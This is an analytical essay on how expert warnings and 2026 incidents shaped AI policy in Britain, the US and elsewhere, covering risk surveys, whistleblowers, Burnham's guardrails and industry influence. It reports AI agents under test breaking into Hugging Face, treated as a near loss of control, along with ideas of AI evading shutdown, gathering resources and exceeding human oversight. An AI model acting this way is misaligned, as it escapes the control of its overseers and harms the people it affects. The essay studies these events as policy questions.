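The taskforce's funding came before the Downing Street meeting, so the meeting cannot explain why the taskforce existed. It may help explain why the taskforce turned from building models to testing them. Other explanations are possible, because ChatGPT had already put AI in the news and the warnings suited Sunak's existing ambition to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation. He could also act on the warnings himself, for example by hiring a team and inviting other leaders, whereas enforcing FLI's pause would have required him to stop American companies from training their models.

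### Reviews that governments commission

The leaders at Bletchley also asked for a scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio chaired both. A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Subject specialists comment on early drafts. Companies, civil-society groups, a group of senior academics, and nominees of governments and international organisations then review a combined draft. AISI shares the administrative work with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

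According to Bengio and colleagues, panel members nominated by governments give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which lets them soften the wording but also makes it awkward for them to disown the result. The AI process gives writers more freedom but leaves governments less committed to the findings. The published list of countries that nominated members of the AI panel for 2026 includes China but not the United States. The writers also make no policy recommendations, so a minister who accepts every finding still has to look elsewhere for advice on what to do.

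### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees can warn about things outsiders never see. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, resigned and wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

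One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign such an agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. A speaker's willingness to lose that much money is good evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence that the warning is correct. Confidentiality rules often prevent employees from showing officials the documents that would show whether a warning is correct.

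Legislators could respond to the letter without deciding how dangerous AI is. A California law of September 2025 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. In July 2026, company employees published another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the speed of AI development. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that whistleblowers were speaking out as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The timing does not show that the whistleblowers prompted the bill. In a poll, more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with the proposal.

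### Whom officials listen to

Officials can seldom check a technical warning themselves, so they judge the person who gives it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey from late 2021 and early 2022 in which 129 US state legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to each about AI. On average, Democrats ranked academics and think tanks second and Republicans ranked them third, though both parties ranked them second on ethical and social questions. The parties differed most over private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

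Two Colorado bills suggest that academic witnesses can help a bill win support from both parties, though weaker opposition could explain the difference just as well. In 2021 insurers and business groups opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academic testified. It passed on a party-line vote. The next year six academics testified on a facial-recognition bill, all in favour of restrictions, and only two witnesses opposed it. That bill attracted more Republican support.

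Legislators also learn from each other. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in which he gave randomly chosen members of a southern state legislature information about real bills and looked at whether their positions changed. The piece also describes research showing that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, their usual allies begin to vote with them more often on that committee's subject. None of this research concerned AI, but it suggests that a warning may spread if it persuades the few members whom colleagues consider well informed.

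*AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. About the same share said experts do. An official who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous gets an answer that the chatbot's developer helped to shape.

### Agreement and something to do

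Experts find it easier to agree on what to study than on how likely a disaster is. The new edition of the Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists research priorities and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei and several government institutes. It sorts the priorities by policy area. Under biological security, for example, it includes studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and wider screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A science minister can fund both without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. But funding research does not by itself produce measures that work, and the contributors say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had.

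Other groups have gone further and asked for particular laws. In Canada, MPs and senators from several parties co-signed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. It cites warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. Those warnings support the claim that the danger is serious, but the signatories of the 2023 statement had not agreed on anything about a ban. The evidence for legal remedies is generally thin. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of the available measures as uncertain. To find the most promising ones, they ran a Delphi study with 24 American specialists. In such studies, experts usually answer in several rounds and see each other's answers in between.

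### How far experts disagree

In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large survey of security specialists, carried out for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The figures depend heavily on the question asked.

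| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Medians 12% and 2% |
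| US security practitioners, published 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% of them gave it at least a 5% chance |

The AI researchers' median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI in general, but 10% for extinction from losing control of AI. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction and so cannot be the more likely outcome. Different respondents answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the longer wording of the second question probably raised the estimate by making the danger easier to imagine. Officials should therefore treat the difference as noise.

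The gap between the experts and the superforecasters has been harder to close. They argued for months during the tournament and hardly changed their minds. In a follow-up study in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. But the two groups gave fairly similar odds of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, so much of their disagreement was about speed. They also looked for events by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The best candidate was independent testers finding that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

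Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers. Most agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. That could mean the arguments persuade people who encounter them, or that people who are already worried look for them. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* said that people who think very capable AI is far away seldom become leaders in AI safety. Any survey of that group will therefore overstate how worried experts are.

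It is more useful for officials to ask which decisions would change between the high and low estimates than to average them all, which gives a figure that hardly anyone believes. Even if the chance of losing a tenth of humanity is 2%, as the superforecasters estimated, a testing institute that costs tens of millions of dollars a year looks cheap. A worldwide halt to development would cost far more, so the case for it depends on the size of the estimate and the chance that the halt would work.

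Unlike most surveys, the security survey included a question about how much risk respondents would tolerate. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61% of respondents thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept to keep American leadership in AI. If they had the same catastrophe in mind as in the table, at least a fifth of them would not accept even a 5% chance. The Institute reports elsewhere that nearly half of the respondents had worked in the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. But FLI paid for the survey, and respondents answered before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models.

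Summaries also tend to hide differences of opinion. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a third of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Yet its lead author describes respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control in that period. A minister who heard only that description would wrongly conclude that most respondents expected this.

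### What policymakers themselves believe

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and about 500 in mid-2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI to be bad overall by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT and FLI's letter both appeared between the two surveys, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement during the second, so it is unclear how much of the change came from expert warnings. Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

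Members of Congress have said little about the more distant dangers. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to collect every member's public statements and another to score them. Few members appeared to take human-level AI seriously, and those who did came from both parties. It describes this method as noisy, and politicians do not say everything they think. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, every member present expressed some fear about AI, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). Their fears differed widely. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force.

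Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran a field experiment on what gets legislators' attention. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly sending each one a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Compared with background alone, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, which the researchers treat as equally effective. Offices in better-staffed legislatures responded more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

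The experiment counted clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, as engagement, so it shows what gets legislators' attention but not what changes their minds. It took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and its emails dealt with economic rivalry and ethics rather than loss of control.

The reports of US state AI committees give a fuller picture, because officials wrote them after months of study. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of the 50 states had such a committee. Eighteen committees had published a report, dated from 2020 to 2025. The researchers scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, with zero for no mention, one for a passing mention and two for a substantial discussion. They also matched every risk in the reports to the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks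 drawn from 65 research documents.

The reports generally gave more space to benefits than to risks. In government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 points and risks scored 21. Half of the reports mentioned that AI can work less well for some groups of people, compared with only 17% of the research documents. But none of the reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which 48% of the research documents discuss. About three reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents.

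The comparison is a little unfair to the states, because the repository consists of documents written to classify risks, while many committees set out to help their state's economy. States also have little responsibility for weapons. Still, nearly all the reports came out after the 2023 statements, so the zero suggests that the warnings that moved Sunak had little influence in the state capitals. The committees had also listened to different people. Of the 35 outsiders who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

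### Did governments hear too narrow a group?

A few days after FLI's letter, Timnit Gebru and three other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models replied that it ignored harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the reproduction of prejudice. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained to Sunak that the people most affected by AI had been shut out. Journalists at Politico found that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices. The foundation had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about extinction.

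The critics have a point about narrowness, because the same people appear in several of the channels. Bengio and Russell signed both statements in 2023, and both help steer the Singapore Consensus. Bengio also chairs the international review, and Russell is one of its senior advisers. FLI organised the pause letter, funded the security survey and has staff among the Singapore contributors. An official who hears the same warning from four sources may therefore be hearing it from one community. Defenders can reply that the review also includes prominent sceptics, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and that many signatories had nothing to gain financially from raising the alarm.

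The evidence that warnings about extinction drew attention away from present harms is weaker. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. However, these were members of the public, who can worry about both at once, while an institute has to divide a fixed budget. The state committees also wrote far more about bias than about loss of control. The critics' claim is better supported at the national and international level. The 2025 edition of the international review covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025,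 it said that the institute would not focus on bias.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three "sociotechnical imaginaries", or shared pictures of the society that science and technology could bring about. They examine one text each from MIRI, which expects disaster; the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects abundance; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, Gebru's organisation, which concentrates on injustice. All three, they argue, present the future as almost fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy, and this leaves governments with fewer options to consider. As a policy example, they cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which set reporting duties by the amount of computation used in training, as if scale and danger were the same. They would prefer governments to monitor AI continuously and judge rules by their practical results.

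Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they do not know how such pictures reach policymakers, and their choice of texts makes the link harder to show. The MIRI text dates from 2025, so it cannot have influenced an order from 2023. MIRI also wants a worldwide ability to halt development, which goes well beyond what most of the 2023 signatories endorsed. A computation threshold also has an ordinary justification, since a developer can estimate computation before training begins, when there is no finished model to test.

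Sceptics also question recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will build more capable successors with little human help. Many of the most urgent warnings depend on this idea. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and developers learn much of what they need to know from real use. Other sceptics add that AI research needs experiments on scarce chips, so even a laboratory with a million automated researchers would have to wait for results.

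Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, replied that the outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder. If AI does all the research, and each doubling of the software's efficiency requires doubling the total research done so far, better software supplies the extra research just fast enough to keep progress steady. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less research than that, and slows if it takes more. They concluded from past gains in software that acceleration was plausible, but the data are thin and the shortage of chips could still prevent it. Kapoor and Davidson both belong to the writing group of the 2026 international review, which describes a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

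Officials have a reason to watch the automation of AI research even if the sceptics are right about its speed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that developers already use AI for major parts of their own safety and oversight work, including safety evaluations. The people in charge may then struggle to verify that oversight.

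## Do incidents move governments more than warnings do?

The experts' letters of 2023 followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six months after the release, the British Prime Minister was discussing existential threats with the heads of AI companies. Because warnings and events tend to come together, it is hard to tell which of them moved a government. The incidents of 2026 are a better test because the warnings were years old by then.

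### The events and the official responses

ChatGPT did no obvious harm on its release, but anyone could try it, including ministers. Rishi Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads who came to Downing Street, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain responded with a testing institute that had no legal powers. The European Union ended up with binding rules partly because it was already negotiating a bill it could amend, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT, and a version of those duties became law in 2024.

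In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and withheld it from public release. AISI tested the model and found it better at cyber offence than any it had tested before. On 15 April two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. They called on company boards to treat cybersecurity as a priority, but the letter was not binding. A writer in The Spectator Australia called the government's response "tepid".

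Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. No government could have learned the cause from OpenAI before then. In Britain, the response in Parliament was Dame Chi Onwurah's letter to the AI minister. According to UK Parliament, she asked about testing, what rules required companies to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

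In September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. On 3 December, nearly five months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, they set dates for some of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face.

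Some incidents stay hidden for longer. A breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 became public only in September. Officials may have acted in private, but voters and most legislators could not react for about three months.

The last event is the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. Staff detected it on the night of Thursday 26 November. The department took many of its online services down as a precaution and confirmed on Saturday that someone had deliberately tried to get into its systems, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued, and the department later reported in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that the main website for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, was running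 again and that it had no evidence of lost customer data.

| Event | When officials could know | What they did | Binding on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | At once, since the launch was public | Britain set up a testing institute within a year; the EU added duties to a pending law | Britain no, EU yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI tested the model itself | British ministers wrote to business leaders | No |
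| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Attack public after three days; OpenAI identified its agents four days later | Questions in the British Parliament; a US accord in September | No |
| DWP attack, November 2026 | Detected by the department; confirmed as deliberate two days later | Three British reviews or investigations; a call for an international agreement | No |

### Harm and demonstration

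Mythos had harmed nobody when Kendall and Jarvis wrote their letter, within a fortnight of the announcement. A test result had served as a focusing event. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also warned of cyber risks to the whole financial system.

One advantage of a test over an attack as evidence is that officials know which model did what, but test conditions differ from those in the real world. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports AISI's caveat that it tested the model under controlled conditions and gave it explicit instructions and access. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, and pointed out that people had issued similar warnings about earlier AI tools. A minister who acts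 on a test is trusting the tester's judgement about how far the result applies to real targets.

The DWP attack clearly caused harm, but the role of AI was uncertain. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The government has not named the tools or the attackers, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment is not a finished forensic finding. If investigators later conclude that AI played little part, the government will have changed its priorities partly because of an ordinary cyberattack.

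Even a confirmed AI attack may reveal less about AI than people assume. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that these attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave the attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Better defences would help against such attacks whether or not anyone regulates AI.

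The Hugging Face intrusion falls somewhere in between, since it began as a test and ended as a break-in at a real company. It was also the closest of these events to the loss of control that experts had warned about, because no human attacker had chosen the target.

### How Andy Burnham changed position

When Burnham took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). But he had not ignored it altogether, since his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended cabinet from the start, as Ahmed (2026) reported that month.

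Warnings reached Burnham, the UK prime minister, through the autumn. In early September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Asked about that report in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the Prime Minister, wrote to Burnham urging a treaty on superintelligence.

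On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute followed on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which outlined the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed. The institute said it was not seeking to make any of them compulsory.

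More warnings came in November, this time about cyberattacks. On the 3rd, the NCSC forecast that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. On the 16th, a House of Lords committee called the government's resilience plans outdated and asked for a cabinet minister to take charge of the subject, according to ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*. The attack on the DWP came ten days later.

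On Saturday 28 November, the day the department confirmed that the attack was deliberate, Burnham phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked them what their research was showing, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. The letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, is dated the next day.

The two directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and independent groups. According to Inc. Russia, which gives the fullest summary of their evidence, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start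 of the year. Neither figure amounts to recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

De Zoete and Burnikell thought partial automation was dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

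The directors said they did not know when AI development would speed up, or by how much. A shortage of computing power or fresh training data could slow it down, as could current models' inability to interpret ambiguous results. In their main conclusion, which Burnham read out to MPs, they said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times carried the full sentence.

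Burnham made his statement on Monday 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Besides announcing the Cabinet committee, he proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
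- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third are procedures that a government could require now. The fourth is mostly an aspiration. The first is an outcome, and AISI's directors had just told Burnham that nobody has reliable evidence of how to achieve it in much more capable systems.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree to these guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". Its leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to begin. AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management, but developers will be free to ignore them. Stuart Harvey, the head of a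 data company, told ITPro that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating in the country, but Burnham announced no such requirement.

### What moved him?

The attack best explains the timing and the domestic measures. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert-led review at the DWP and a rapid review of cyber defences across government. He also mentioned work that was already under way. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been before Parliament since 2025, and a National Cyber Action Plan due nine days later can hardly have been a response to the attack.

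But the attack cannot explain why Burnham talked about recursive self-improvement. Someone had apparently used AI against a government department, which is misuse, while the AISI letter was about companies losing control of their own systems. Tighter security at the DWP would not prevent that loss of control, and a perfectly controllable model could still help a criminal. The substance of the speech came from the letter, and before that from AISI's work in October and Burnham's own promise at the UN.

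The effect of the calls is harder to assess. They came before the date on the letter and covered much of the same ground, but Amodei and Hassabis had been giving similar warnings since 2023. Britain's turn to lead the G20 would have given Burnham an occasion for a diplomatic plan regardless of what happened that week. Politics may also have played a part. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted in The Week, thought Downing Street felt a need to "show that it has a grip on the issue". The attack probably brought forward and amplified a change that had begun by September. Nobody outside Downing Street can say whether the letter would have had the same effect in a quiet week.

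The writer Tom Ough gave Burnham some credit for changing his mind, but thought "it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". The dates partly support Ough's criticism. AISI had seen by February that AI's cyber abilities were accelerating. Anthropic had published its 26% figure in September, and the Hugging Face intrusion happened in the month Burnham took office. Little of the important evidence in the letter was new to people who followed the subject.

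In Burnham's defence, he had been Prime Minister for only four months, and he had made AI standards part of British policy two months before the attack. Ough's criticism is fair about the attention Burnham gave the subject but weaker about his policy, because the measures he proposed in November were not much stronger than those he had backed in September.

The incident that moved him was the DWP attack, which disrupted a service that millions of British people use. The Hugging Face intrusion was much closer to what AISI feared, but it happened to an American company during an American company's test. A government seems to respond more to an incident that affects its own country than to one that fits the warning.

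### Would a warning shot settle the matter?

People who worry about AI often expect a "warning shot", a limited disaster or near miss that convinces governments to act before anything worse happens. On 30 July campaigners wrote to the US administration to ask for an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion and urge action "before a warning shot becomes a preventable disaster" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident*, 2026).

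Paul Christiano is among those who read the intrusion as a warning. He led safety work at the US government's testing centre from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), speaking only for himself, he says the intrusion followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim at complete control. Around 2013 he had expected problems of control to grow gradually, and the smaller failure did come first, as he had hoped. Yet he now puts the chance of a takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

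A warning shot would resolve the matter only if people agreed on what it showed and what to do about it, and after the Hugging Face intrusion they didn't. The campaigners wanted an investigation to prepare the way for rules on testing and disclosure. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued for a worldwide ban. The White House settled for voluntary controls. Someone who thinks the main problem was a badly secured test will want better-secured tests, and the intrusion alone doesn't prove them wrong.

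Incidents often lead only to inquiries. Onwurah's letter obliged the minister to answer some questions but changed no rule. After the attack on the DWP, the government promised to amend its cybersecurity bill, but according to 10 Downing Street, the amendment commits it only to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Health, energy and water providers will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the DWP may not have to.

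An inquiry can produce the evidence that a later law needs, which is what the American campaigners wanted. It can also let a government look busy until people lose interest. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening in the first few weeks.

### Who has a plan ready?

The Iraq war suggests that a crisis can be dangerous even when it leads to action. From 1997 a group of American conservatives argued for removing Saddam Hussein. When George W. Bush became president in 2001, they were one faction among several in his administration, and he had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy. Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September that year, but the attacks seemed to confirm the group's general view that hostile states and terrorists threatened the United States, and its members already had a policy to offer. In March 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons of mass destruction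 that turned out not to exist.

The public had not been demanding an invasion before the administration began to argue for one. Senior officials chose a response that had little to do with the event. On this argument, an AI disaster could likewise let whichever group is best prepared choose the response. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, power might go to people whose main concern is an AI takeover, or to people who want their own country to build the strongest systems first. Whichever group won might still choose a bad plan or carry out a good one badly.

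This is one case, and people remember it because it was so extreme. Covid-19 killed far more people than the attacks of 2001, yet members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. Writing a plan is also not enough. The State Department had prepared long studies of how to govern Iraq after the invasion, but the officials in charge largely set them aside.

Burnham's response fits the argument quite well, though with far lower stakes. The attack was apparently a case of misuse, but it gave new prominence to a plan about loss of control because AISI already had one. AISI had published its list of practices seven weeks earlier, and its plan was voluntary, which may be why Burnham's was too. Jones also had a plan ready for a treaty, and ControlAI had one for a ban on superintelligence, but neither was officially advising the Prime Minister in the week of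 the attack. If this pattern holds, the quality of the response to the next incident depends on the work people do beforehand, including checking whether their remedies are any good.

### Did public concern follow?

In Britain, the public wanted regulation well before the incidents of 2026. In September 2025 City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator. About 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI, and 90% wanted developers to get approval before training the most advanced models. Despite this support and its own manifesto promise of binding rules, Labour had not published a bill after more than a year in office.

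American voters had a chance to express their views on AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Most of their anger was about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

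In another poll, by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two results are probably compatible, because a voter can call several issues major, including AI, but nearly everyone will name something else when asked which one mattered most. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the same pattern for data centres, which were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one.

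The year's incidents probably caused little of this. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, taken a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. A September poll covered by PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also found that Americans had become more worried over the past year about AI's effect on the environment.

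Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that the voters he heard felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. That mood could equally help a politician who wants stricter safety testing or one who only wants to stop a building project.

The election may still affect safety policy, because Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* judges that this has made safety legislation more likely. Some proposals respond directly to incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party group in the House that plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on them. It also describes a bill that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting to expand safety incident reporting and require audits of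 recursive self-improvement. Some Democrats have suggested a special panel to deal with AI as a whole, but several of the party's incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against it in November because it would take the subject away from their committees.

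## What happens when AI companies oppose action, and when they support it?

In 2025 OpenAI lobbied against the bill that became California's AI safety law. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked the state to make that law stricter. DuPont similarly went from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them once it expected regulation anyway. A company may ask for rules because it has learned something about the danger, or only because it expects to be regulated.

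### How companies influence officials

People who worry about industry influence usually talk about "regulatory capture". *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a policy that harms the public interest and that industry influence helped bring about. Lobbying that leads to a good law doesn't count, and neither does a bad law that companies didn't influence. Capture is hard to prove under this definition because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts in the study named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

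Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others or supply the standards that officials then treat as normal, came up in 15 interviews. Direct lobbying came up in 13, influence through academics in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

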